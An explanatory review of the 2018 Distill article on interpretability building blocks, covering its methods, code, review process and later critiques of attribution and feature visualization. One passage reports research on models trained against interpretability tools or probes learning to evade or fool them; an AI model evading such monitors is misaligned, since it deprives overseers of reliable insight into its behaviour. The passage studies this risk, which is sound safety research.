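# "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (Distill, 2018) and how later research judged it

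## What the article set out to do in 2018

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) is an interactive article about how to look inside a neural network that classifies images. Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert, Katherine Ye and Alexander Mordvintsev published it in the online journal Distill on March 6, 2018. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain in human terms how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Researchers already had methods for picturing what a part of a network responds to, and separate methods for estimating how much a part contributed to an answer. Olah and his colleagues combined the two in clickable diagrams and released their code in a library called Lucid.

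### Layers, neurons and channels

Engineers train an image classifier by showing it many labelled pictures and gradually adjusting its weights (the numbers it calculates with) until it gives the labels they want. Nobody writes rules for telling a beagle from a retriever, and a person who reads the weights learns almost nothing about how the classifier does it.

The network in the article is GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its design and how the team won that year's ImageNet image recognition contest with it. They trained the 22-layer network on about 1.2 million labelled images to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The contest counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the five best guesses. By that measure, the winning entry, which averaged seven networks over 144 crops of each image, erred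 on 6.67% of images. One network with one crop erred on 10.07%.

A photograph enters GoogLeNet as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones by running a set of detectors. A detector is, roughly, a small block of weights. The network multiplies the numbers in one patch of the layer below by these weights, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The result is an activation. The network repeats this calculation with the same detector across the whole picture. Detectors in the first layers end up responding to edges. Later detectors work on the results of earlier ones and respond to textures, then to parts of objects, such as ears and snouts.

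Olah and colleagues picture a layer's output as a cube of activations. Two sides of the cube are the horizontal and vertical positions in the image, and the third is the list of detectors. In layer mixed4d, which the article uses for its opening figure, the cube measures 14 by 14 by 528, so one photograph produces 103,488 activations. Each cell of the cube is a neuron, which is one detector at one position. A channel is a slice of the cube containing one detector at all 196 positions. A column through the cube holds the activations of all 528 detectors at one position.

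A gradient is the rate at which one number in the network changes when another changes slightly. Training uses gradients to determine which way to move each weight. The methods in the article use them to study a trained network without changing its weights.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful". The authors were still trying to find out why. Success on a network chosen for this reason is weak evidence that the methods would work on others. The article provided code for trying them on other models, and said the basic approach would carry over to networks outside vision.

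### Feature visualization and attribution

Feature visualization means making an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how changing each pixel would affect the activation, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats. Without constraints this produces more noise, so researchers add some, for instance that neighbouring pixels should be similar, as they are in photographs. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used the method on whole classes. Their images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, a training fault that researchers could easily miss if they tested the network only on ordinary photographs.

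One could also search a photo collection for pictures that activate the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, preferred optimization because photographs don't separate what causes a unit to fire from what merely tends to appear with the cause. In one of their examples, a unit seems from photographs to detect baseballs, but the optimized image raises the possibility that it detects stripes. David Koop (2021) reproduces this example in his lecture slides *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*.

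Attribution is an estimate of how much one part of a network, or of the input, contributed to an output. The 2018 article opens with a photograph of a puppy and a kitten together, and the question of why GoogLeNet would answer "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". For each of six channels, it gives the amount the channel adds to or takes from each class's score, and Koop reproduces these numbers too. The first channel adds 1.22 to the score for Labrador retriever and takes 0.40 from the score for tiger cat, a net 1.63 in favour of the dog (the published figures are rounded). Another channel favours the cat, mostly because it takes 1.24 from Labrador retriever, while it adds only 0.30 to tiger cat. Each channel's feature visualization appears next to its numbers, and from these pictures the authors concluded that several floppy-ear detectors mattered for the dog and pointy ears for the cat.

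A reader needs both methods to get that far. The numbers alone would describe a channel the reader knew only by its index, and the pictures alone wouldn't show whether floppy ears affected the answer.

### From DeepDream to the article

The work goes back to a side project by Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google in Zurich whose team kept spam and pornography out of search results. According to Arthur I. Miller's *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev wrote the first code in the early hours of May 18, 2015. He fed a photograph into a trained network, stopped at a middle layer, and altered the picture to strengthen whatever that layer had begun to detect. Repeating this creates a feedback loop in which a cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more birdlike, so the bird detectors respond more strongly on the next pass, until a detailed bird appears in the sky. Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka described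 the technique publicly that June and released the code in *DeepDream* (2015) on July 1. Many artists began using it.

According to the statement of contributions at the end of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the project began with interface demonstrations that Mordvintsev made in 2015. These combined feature visualizations with activations and with dimensionality reduction, which refers to techniques for reducing many numbers to a few that can be shown on a screen. The statement also credits him with the earliest form of many of the article's ideas.

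The 2017 article moved from whole layers to single neurons and channels, and Schubert made an appendix with a picture for every channel in GoogLeNet. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that feature visualization would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. They called it "one of the fundamental building blocks" to combine with other tools, wording that reappeared in the next article's title. In a Google announcement with the same title as the new article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) said the 2017 work had not explained how these neurons connect to what the network does in practice. Olah had started working on that gap in early 2017, before the 2017 article appeared, by generalizing Mordvintsev's demonstrations and adding attribution to them.

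Ye prototyped early interfaces for attribution to positions in the image. Johnson built the flow diagram that links groups of neurons across layers, and he and Olah coined the term "semantic dictionary" for a display that pairs activations with pictures. Satyanarayan made most of the final interfaces, and Carter contributed heavily to the design. Satyanarayan and Olah wrote the text. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote most of Lucid, and Olah wrote most of the code for attribution and for grouping neurons.

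Distill was a peer-reviewed machine learning journal that judged articles on both their science and the quality of their explanations, and made the reviews of published articles public. Carter and Olah (2017) announced its launch in *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning*, complaining that traditional venues could not carry interactive diagrams and that people who made them therefore got little academic credit.

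### The complaint about existing work

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" criticized a divide between two research communities. Olah and colleagues wrote that machine learning researchers had developed feature visualization, attribution and dimensionality reduction separately, and had neglected the displays through which people would use them. Researchers in human-computer interaction had begun to build rich displays for neural networks, but had not engaged deeply with these methods. Olah and colleagues acknowledged a few exceptions in both groups.

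"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" argued that users were left with "impoverished interfaces". Its main example was the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image to which a method attributes the output. The article argued that a single pixel is a poor unit of explanation because its meaning depends on its neighbours, changes with brightness and contrast, and is very far from a concept like "Labrador retriever". It also objected that a traditional saliency map covers one class at a time and gives the user no way to probe further. A map might show that the region around a dog's ear mattered, but not whether the network had detected an ear, fur or an edge there.

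"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" proposed treating each interpretability method as a component, applying it to the hidden layers between input and output, and combining the components according to what a user wants to know. The authors thought the possible combinations followed a kind of grammar that researchers could explore systematically. They also knew that a combination can be convenient to use even when one of its components gives wrong answers. They called their interfaces speculative and discussed reliability in a section at the end.

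### What the authors promised

Some of the article's promises concerned diagrams its authors had already built. It promised to explain how a network assembles a decision, as well as what the network detects. With these diagrams, a reader could start from "Labrador retriever", find the channels that contributed most to it, and click on one to see which channels in earlier layers had contributed to that channel.

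"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also aimed to keep the information at human scale. It estimated that, with its method, a person would need hours to work through the long tail of channels that each shift the output slightly, and splitting channels into neurons makes the problem far worse. It therefore gathered neurons that act together into a small number of groups, which loses some detail and requires computing new groups for every image.

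The remaining promises were for interfaces that Olah and colleagues had only imagined. One would trace a network's behaviour back to its training examples. Koh and Liang had proposed a method in 2017 for estimating which training images most influenced a given classification. Olah and colleagues wanted to extend it to the network's internal features, so that a user could find out which images had most caused the floppy-ear detectors to fire and, separately, which had most caused those detectors to count in favour of "Labrador retriever".

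"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also expressed hope for interfaces that compare models: one network at several points in its training, a network before and after transfer to a new task, or a whole family of networks at once. The article noted an obstacle, which is that separately trained networks have no common list of neurons, so someone must first work out which neurons correspond, if any do.

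The broadest promise, made in the conclusion, is that if researchers could make such interfaces powerful and trustworthy, interpretability would help people exercise "meaningful human oversight" and build fair and safe AI systems. The authors gave no way to test or measure this, so it is harder to check than the other promises.

The article's most ambitious proposal was to use the interfaces to change networks as well as study them. Developers can already train a model on human judgments of its outputs, but Olah and colleagues saw two ways this could fail. A model's bias may be too subtle for an evaluator to identify a specific fault, or its way of making decisions may have bad consequences that never arise during training. Feedback on the decision process itself might catch both problems and train models to make decisions "for the right reasons". The researchers thought this was technically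 feasible because nearly all their techniques are differentiable, meaning that a training algorithm can compute gradients through them.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" warns in parentheses that training a model on interpretability feedback "may lead to the model fooling us". Such training optimizes the model to look right in the interface, which it can do while its decision process stays wrong. The section on reliability adds that this training puts interpretability methods in an adversarial setting, where whether they can be trusted matters far more.

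Later researchers have continued to discuss both the proposal and the warning. Evan Hubinger, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), quoted the passage and explained the idea as making transparency part of the training objective, instead of using interpretability only for a last check on a finished model. Neel Nanda, in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), describes the usual objection that such training may fail to fix the behaviour and also ruin the tools auditors would need to discover the failure. Nanda still wants the research done, because whether a model acted for the right reasons may be much easier to specify using its internals than its outputs, and because researchers can measure how badly such training damages the tools.

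*Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), a statement of plans by the interpretability company Goodfire, accepts the 2018 warning in the simplest case. If developers train a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) to detect an unwanted behaviour, and then train the model directly against the probe, the model learns to evade it. Goodfire reports better results from a variant meant to reduce hallucinations, in which the probe reads a frozen copy of the model and supplies only a reward. This method kept working through billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The result covers only one behaviour, and it relied on an automatic probe, whereas Olah and colleagues had in mind a person using an interface. Still, it suggests that the danger they described depends a good deal on how the training signal reaches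 the model.

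## How the interfaces are computed

For every interface in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a program first runs one photograph through GoogLeNet and records the cube of activations at a chosen layer. The interfaces differ in how they divide the cube and what they compute from the pieces. Olah and colleagues published the code as notebooks that include explanations and can be run in a web browser.

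The notebooks use Lucid, which its makers describe as "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream". Lucid needs version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, because Lucid's volunteer maintainers did not add support for version 2. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Lucid was last changed in February 2023 and is archived. Lim Swee Kiat adapted the library to PyTorch, a rival framework, under the name Lucent, and Tom Lieberum developed it further. Lucent's *Notebook Library* includes activation grids but has no notebook for semantic dictionaries or neuron groups, so rerunning those two requires TensorFlow 1 or rewriting the code.

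### Semantic dictionaries

A semantic dictionary shows what the network detected most strongly at one position in the photograph. The program in Lucid sorts the channels by their activation at that position and keeps the top four. It displays a feature visualization of each channel, with a bar whose height is proportional to the activation. The display starts at the position with the largest single activation in the layer, and readers can move the mouse over the photograph to see the four strongest channels at other positions.

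The pictures of the channels do not depend on the photograph. Making a full set takes a few hours on a graphics processor, so Lucid includes ready-made sets for eight of GoogLeNet's layers, and the program only looks up the ones it needs.

Olah and colleagues used pictures because they thought words lose too much, although they also talked about "floppy ear" detectors. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and long the ears are and in what surrounds them. Some patterns are familiar to the eye but have no good name, such as the column of light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn abstractions that people have never needed. For a network that processes sound, Olah and colleagues suggested using audio clips instead of pictures.

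The top four channels are the ones that fired most, but they may not have mattered most for the answer. The display also depends on each channel having its own meaning. Lucid's developers warned that neuron groups might work better for networks where meaningful ideas are more entangled.

### Activation grids

An activation grid covers the whole photograph with one picture per position, each representing the entire column of activations there. No two columns are quite alike, so the program has to make each picture by optimization rather than look it up.

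Here v is the recorded column, and h is the column of activations that the picture produces in the network. The program adjusts the picture to increase the dot product h · v, the sum of the products of matching entries. Channels that fired strongly in response to the photograph have large entries in v, so the picture ends up exciting mainly those channels.

A weakness of the dot product is that it also grows when h simply gets larger, even if its proportions are wrong. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a later Distill article that applies the technique to averaged activations from a million photographs, uses an objective that gives more weight to the proportions:

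(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With n = 0, the formula gives the plain dot product. Each increase of 1 in n multiplies the result by the cosine similarity of h and v, which is 1 when the two columns have the same proportions and lower when they don't.

Lucid's *Activation Grids* begins with a deliberately naive program that optimizes all 196 pictures for mixed4d independently. Neighbouring pictures can therefore be inconsistent, with some dog snouts facing left and others right. The program can also run out of memory on large grids, which are typical of the early layers.

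The better version deals with incoherence by letting the pictures share some parameters. It first uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a table by combining a few parts, to find six patterns that recur across the 196 columns and measure how strongly each is present at each position. Each position's picture is then 0.7 times its own image plus 0.5 times a blend of six shared images, weighted by those strengths. The optimizer adjusts all of these images together. Positions with similar columns draw on the same shared images, so the snouts in their pictures tend to face the same way. Each position's own image has a full set of parameters, so the optimizer could still produce any picture there, but sharing makes consistent pictures easier to find.

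To save memory, the program runs only 64 randomly chosen pictures through the network at each step. Over the notebook's 1,024 steps, each picture goes through the network about 334 times on average.

This grid alone would mislead, because optimization can produce a vivid picture even where the network detected very little. Olah and colleagues therefore scaled the area of each cell by the magnitude of its activation column. They also put grids from several layers side by side, so that a reader can see the network detect edges in a photograph at earlier layers and parts of animals at later ones.

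### Attribution to positions and channels

Neither display shows whether a detection affected the answer. For that, Olah and colleagues multiplied how strongly a neuron fired by how sensitive the class score was to it:

attribution of a neuron = a × ∂s/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, s is the score for one class, and ∂s/∂a is the gradient. If a neuron's activation is 3 and the score for "Labrador retriever" rises by 0.2 for each extra unit of activation, the neuron's attribution is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A neuron that did not fire has an attribution of zero, even if the score is very sensitive to it.

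The score is the number the network computes for a class just before the softmax, a final step that turns all 1,000 scores into probabilities. Attribution to a probability would be harder to interpret, because the probability of "Labrador retriever" also falls when any other class's score rises.

Adding up these products gives two summaries of a layer. The attribution of a position is the sum over all 528 channels at that position, and the attribution of a channel is the sum over all 196 positions. Both summaries add up to the same total because they use the same products.

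The formula treats everything between the neuron and the score as a weighted sum. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains that this is right for mixed5b, the last layer before the scores, because the relationship there is linear. From mixed4d the relationship is non-linear, so the formula only approximates it. Olah and colleagues didn't think any existing attribution method was clearly correct, and they picked a simple one that others could replace. Fong (2019) developed one possible replacement in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. It finds the important channels of a hidden layer by perturbing their activations, and needs no linear approximation of the later layers.

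To display positions, the program computes the attribution of every position to all 1,000 classes. Ordinary gradients would take a separate backward pass through the network for each class. The activation atlas code in Lucid avoids this by setting every position except one to zero and passing that position's activations forward through the linear approximation of the later layers, which gives the effect on all the class scores at once. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* then uses dimensionality reduction to fit each position's 1,000 numbers into a single overlay on the activation grid. A reader who points at a cell sees a list of the classes it supports most.

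Earlier methods had also attributed classes to positions in a hidden layer. One of them, Grad-CAM, averages the gradient over all positions, giving each channel one weight for the whole image, whereas Olah and colleagues kept a separate gradient at every position. They also objected that these methods project the result back onto the photograph without showing what the hidden layer detected there.

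The same calculation works between two hidden layers. The program replaces the class score with an activation from a later layer, and the gradient measures how much each earlier neuron contributed to that activation. The clickable channel diagram uses this calculation in both directions, so a reader can also find the later-layer channels that a given channel supports most.

Max pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small patch, causes two problems when a gradient is kept for each position. The first is that only the largest activation in a patch receives any gradient. If three activations in a patch are 5, 4 and 1 and the rest are zero, the 5 receives all of the gradient and the 4 receives none, although a slightly different photograph might have reversed their order. The second is that the patches overlap unevenly, so some positions have more chances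 to receive gradient than others, and a checkerboard pattern appears in the heatmap. For spatial attribution, Olah and colleagues divided the gradient within each patch in proportion to activation (50%, 40% and 10% in this example) and cancelled out the checkerboard pattern. Both corrections make the heatmap easier to read by departing from the network's true gradient.

### Neuron groups

Each way of slicing the cube has a drawback. A sum over channels shows where the evidence was but not which detector supplied it. If one detector at a position adds 1 to the score and another subtracts 1, the position looks irrelevant. A sum over positions identifies the floppy-ear detector but not where it fired, and activity that helps in one corner of the image can cancel activity that hurts in another. Looking at single neurons keeps all of this detail, but there are far too many to examine.

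Olah and colleagues looked for better units by exploiting redundancy. Many channels and positions activate together, so a reader could treat them as one unit, and an overview can leave out the many others that barely activate.

The program in Lucid flattens the 14 by 14 by 528 cube into a table with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. NMF then approximates this table A as a product of two smaller ones:

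A ≈ S × C

S has 196 rows and 6 columns, and C has 6 rows and 528 columns. Neither can contain negative numbers. Each of the six groups consists of a column of S, which gives its strength at every position, and a row of C, which gives its mixture of channels. Together, S and C contain 4,344 numbers, about a twenty-fourth as many as the original.

GoogLeNet's activations are never negative, so the restriction to non-negative numbers suits them. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the restriction makes the approximation less efficient than an unrestricted one with the same number of groups. They preferred the restricted version because its groups seemed to them more independent and meaningful, though they did not measure this.

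To draw a group, the program makes a feature visualization of the group's mixture of channels and a heatmap of its strength at each position in the photograph. To estimate how much the group contributes to a class score, the program multiplies the strengths by the mixture, which rebuilds a full cube containing only that group's share of the activations. It then applies the single-neuron formula to the cube, multiplying each entry by the gradient of the class score and adding up the results.

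The program computes new groups for every photograph, so group 1 in a picture of a dog is unrelated to group 1 in a picture of flowers. The user chooses the number of groups, and Lucid's flower example has five. Olah and colleagues pointed to other work on directions that keep their meaning across images, which would be more useful for comparing examples. Later tools such as the LENS Project find a set of concepts for each class instead of each image.

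### The dog and the cat

The Lucid notebook applies this to the photograph of the puppy and the kitten. It finds six groups in mixed4d and orders them from left to right by where each is strongest in the photograph. It then prints each group's contribution to two class scores. The last column below is the first contribution minus the second.

| Group, left to right | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
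|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | -0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | -0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | -1.20 | -1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | -0.53 | 1.18 | -1.71 |
| 6 | -2.12 | 0.77 | -2.89 |
| Total | 4.37 | -0.17 | 4.54 |

(The differences come from the unrounded figures.)

Groups 1 and 2 supply nearly all the evidence for the dog, and both count slightly against the cat. Groups 5 and 6 do the reverse, though group 6 mainly lowers the score for "Labrador retriever" and adds only 0.77 to "tiger cat".

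The middle rows are easier to misread. Group 4 adds about 0.7 to both classes, so it looks like evidence for a Labrador in the first column alone, but it has almost no effect on the choice between dog and cat. Group 3 lowers both scores, but it lowers the cat's by more, so it favours the dog by 0.78. A conventional saliency map for "Labrador retriever" alone would correspond to the first column, and its reader would misjudge how both groups affect that choice.

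The totals differ from the network's scores for the two classes. For example, if a score is max(0, 2a - 3) and a is 4, the score is 5, but the gradient is 2, so the attribution is 4 × 2 = 8. The difference comes from the -3, a constant that the network adds whatever the photograph contains. GoogLeNet has many such constants in the layers after mixed4d, and the formula doesn't include them in any group's attribution. The six groups also only approximate the activations, so the totals omit whatever NMF failed to capture.

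The minus sign in front of 0.17 therefore doesn't mean that the network gave "tiger cat" a low probability. Even a true score of -0.17 wouldn't mean that, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the 1,000 scores. The individual figures also call for caution because Lucid's code for this example uses the ordinary gradient through max pooling, without the corrections that Olah and colleagues made for spatial attribution.

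### Groups across several layers

Olah and colleagues also wanted a flow diagram showing how groups in one layer build up groups in the next. If the program factorizes each layer separately, the groups may not match up. A group in the lower layer could feed half its activity into one higher group and half into another, which would make the diagram hard to follow.

The paper's solution was to make the lower layer's factorization take account of the groups in the higher layer. If there are two higher groups, and a lower-layer neuron with activation 6 has an attribution of 2 to the first and -1 to the second, the program ignores the signs and splits the 6 in the same ratio, into 4 and 2. After the program does this for every neuron, the table has two columns for each channel, and NMF tends to put together activity that affects the same higher group. The program then merges each channel's two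 columns to get groups over the original channels.

As a side effect, the factorization tends to put parts of the image in separate groups when a channel contributes to different higher groups in those parts, even if the channel is detecting the same thing in each. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" expresses doubt about this formulation and suggests that someone might replace it.

A designer can also change what the factorization preserves best. Olah and colleagues factorized the activations, which gives priority to what the network detected. Factorizing the gradients would favour whatever could change the network's output, and factorizing the attributions would favour what caused the current output.

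### The design space

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents all of these interfaces as points in one design space. A designer chooses what content to display, such as activations or attributions, and how to present it, whether through feature visualization or an ordinary chart or heatmap. The designer also chooses which layers to show and what units to split them into: positions, channels, neurons or groups. Operations filter the content or carry it from one layer or set of units to another. Olah and colleagues considered describing the space with a formal grammar, but preferred to draw it as a grid with layers along one side and units along the other.

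The article's opening figure, which compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat", takes three steps in this scheme. First, the designer splits layer mixed4d into channels and presents them by feature visualization. Second, attribution to the two output classes filters the 528 channels down to the few that matter for the comparison, and the figure prints their contributions as numbers. Third, the figure restores some of the spatial information lost in the sum over positions. When a reader points at a channel, its activations appear as a heatmap over the photograph. The heatmap shows where the channel fired but not which of those places contributed to the score, because it contains activations, not attributions.

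Changing one choice produces a different interface. If the designer splits mixed4d into neuron groups instead of channels but still attributes to the same two classes, the result is the table of six groups above. Olah and colleagues also allowed for new kinds of units, such as training images or the network's weights.

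## The authors' doubts, the published reviews and later tests

The diagrams in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* rely on two assumptions that Olah and colleagues questioned in a section on trust near the end. The first is that a neuron means roughly the same thing from one photograph to the next, and that its feature visualization shows this meaning accurately. The second is that attribution makes sense and that existing methods can be trusted to do it.

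### Whether neurons have stable meanings

Olah and colleagues defended the pictures by citing their 2017 study of GoogLeNet, in which many neurons seemed to correspond to meaningful ideas. They had made the pictures without a generative model (a second network trained to produce realistic images), so that anything in a picture would be there because it made the neuron fire. They had also looked at photographs that activated each neuron to different degrees, and used the optimizer to make several deliberately varied pictures for each neuron.

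Many other neurons had no such clear meaning. Some were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A semantic dictionary with one picture per neuron could then show a car where the network had detected a cat. Olah and colleagues suggested showing several varied pictures for such a neuron, or "rotating" the dictionary by replacing single channels with mixtures of channels that are easier to tell apart. Neuron groups partly do this, but only for one photograph at a time. Olah and colleagues did not say how common polysemantic neurons were.

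Olah and colleagues also noted that adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network, can fool its individual detectors. They thought people could still find it useful to think of a feature as a detector even if it was flawed.

### Path-dependence

Olah and colleagues were less sure about attribution. They wrote that recent work suggested many current techniques were unreliable, and that one might wonder whether the whole idea was flawed. When an output comes from an interaction between inputs, there may be no single right way to divide the credit among them.

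For example, suppose y = x₁ × x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so y is 6. The gradient of y with respect to x₁ is 3, so activation times gradient gives x₁ a credit of 2 × 3 = 6. It also gives x₂ a credit of 3 × 2 = 6. The credits add up to 12, which is twice the output.

One could instead start with both inputs at zero, raise them to their final values, and credit each input with the change in y while it rises. If x₁ rises first, y stays at zero because x₂ is still zero. y then increases by 6 as x₂ rises, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ rises first, x₁ gets all the credit.

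| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Raise x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Raise x₂, then x₁ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Raise both together in proportion | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Olah and colleagues meant this when they called attribution "path-dependent". The last row uses the path from integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. It gives a tidy answer here, but the straight line is still only one of the possible paths.

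Olah and colleagues did not think path-dependence was a concern between adjacent layers, because the mapping between them is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they believed that path-dependence did not dominate, because in their experience attribution from the output to high-level features had been much more consistent than attribution to the input. They published no measurements to support this. The opening figure depends on this second, weaker argument, since several layers separate mixed4d from the class scores.

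"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" suggested that an interface could show users how path-dependent an attribution is, though the paper's own diagrams do not. It also proposed, as a general standard, that a display should not lead people from correct information to wrong conclusions about the model. The authors admitted that their interfaces could be improved.

### The editor and the reviewers

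Olah and Carter had launched Distill, so Justin Gilmer handled the article as acting editor. The reviewers were Qiqi Yan, Guillaume Alain and a third who remained anonymous. Yan had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients, so at least one reviewer specialized in attribution.

Distill conducted peer review through issues on GitHub, a site for hosting and discussing code. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* ends with links to its three reviews, which are not summarized here.

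Distill (2018) described problems with its review process in an editorial update that August. Its community was small and full of social ties, so it often needed acting editors, and it had been finding them through its steering committee. Editors had also been coaching authors, for as much as 20 to 80 hours per article, and some had both mentored authors and decided whether to publish them. Distill ended the coaching and introduced a procedure for choosing acting editors. Under the later rules, an acting editor should be at arm's length from the authors. Gilmer worked at Google Brain, the research group thanked for its support in the article's acknowledgements, although the rules also describe prior relationships as inevitable in a small field.

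### Saliency maps from randomized networks

Seven months after the article appeared, its acting editor co-authored an influential test of attribution, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output, and made a new saliency map for the same photograph after each step. A map that hardly changes when the learned weights are gone cannot help anyone find a fault in what the network learned.

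They tried this on Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and on smaller networks trained to recognize digits and clothing. The plain gradient maps and the Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network.

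In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. These networks could do no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what digits look like.

The most relevant result for the 2018 article concerns the input multiplied by its gradient, because Olah and colleagues used the same product at hidden layers. A person could still make out the bird in these maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of Inception v3. The product keeps the shape of the input even if the gradient is noise, especially where much of the input is zero. But when they compared the maps with their signs included, the rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were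 random.

Hidden layers in GoogLeNet also contain many zeros, so a heatmap showing the size of the attribution at each position could look convincing for the same reason. This is less of a concern for the "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" figures, because readers also use the signs of the attributions. But this is an inference from results on pixels. The only hidden-layer methods in the experiment were Grad-CAM and a variant that multiplies it by guided backpropagation. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that it is correct.

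*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed how much the tests can establish. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained networks looked different from those for a random one. Both guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient passed this modified test, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either. The outcome had depended on the images and the task as well as on the method.

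*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that don't modify gradients during backpropagation were sensitive to randomized weights. This finding doesn't cover the Distill article's position heatmaps, because Olah and colleagues altered the gradient at max pooling to make them.

### A proof that attribution can be uninformative

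Randomization tests can reveal bad methods, but a method that passes may still be bad. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) instead studied what a person can infer from an attribution, and proved a limit for a large family of methods.

The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input receives the attribution it would have had alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

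Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output. Specificity is the chance that the user correctly accepts one of these behaviours when the model has it, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting the other. Both refer to the worst case over all models under consideration. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

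specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip, which gets 0.5 on both, already reaches this limit. The theorem requires the class of models to include certain piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do.

Two models with a single input x show why. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the actual input x = 1. Model A is y = x. In model B, y rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both. Yet raising x slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's. The proof constructs such pairs for any attribution and any two local behaviours by changing what the models do far from the actual input.

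Worst cases might be rare in practice, and Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledged that structure in real data could make the methods work. They therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could identify which way to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

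None of this directly refutes the attribution in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Activation times gradient isn't complete, as the total of 12 in the multiplication example shows, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, and Olah and colleagues had already rejected pixels as units of explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that most attribution methods correctly identify a linear model, which gives some support to the claim about adjacent layers.

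They did prove that the plain gradient reliably detects whether an output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in an input. This is less helpful than it seems, because someone who asks how much the floppy-ear detectors contributed to "Labrador retriever" wants to know the effect of a large change, such as removing the detectors entirely.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommended defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. In their example, checking whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs for perfect specificity and more than 90% sensitivity, even with a limit on how steeply the output can change. Testing hidden layers takes less computation but answers a narrower question. With six neuron groups, a program could delete each group in turn, rerun the later layers and record how the two scores change. Olah and colleagues did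 not report such a check on their figures.

### Predicting activations from pictures

Experiments on feature visualization are closer to how the article uses it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the 2017 method on hidden channels of GoogLeNet. The article's semantic dictionaries use these channels and this kind of picture.

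Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either feature visualizations or photographs from the ImageNet collection, and they included images that activated the channel very strongly and images that activated it very little. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and more confident.

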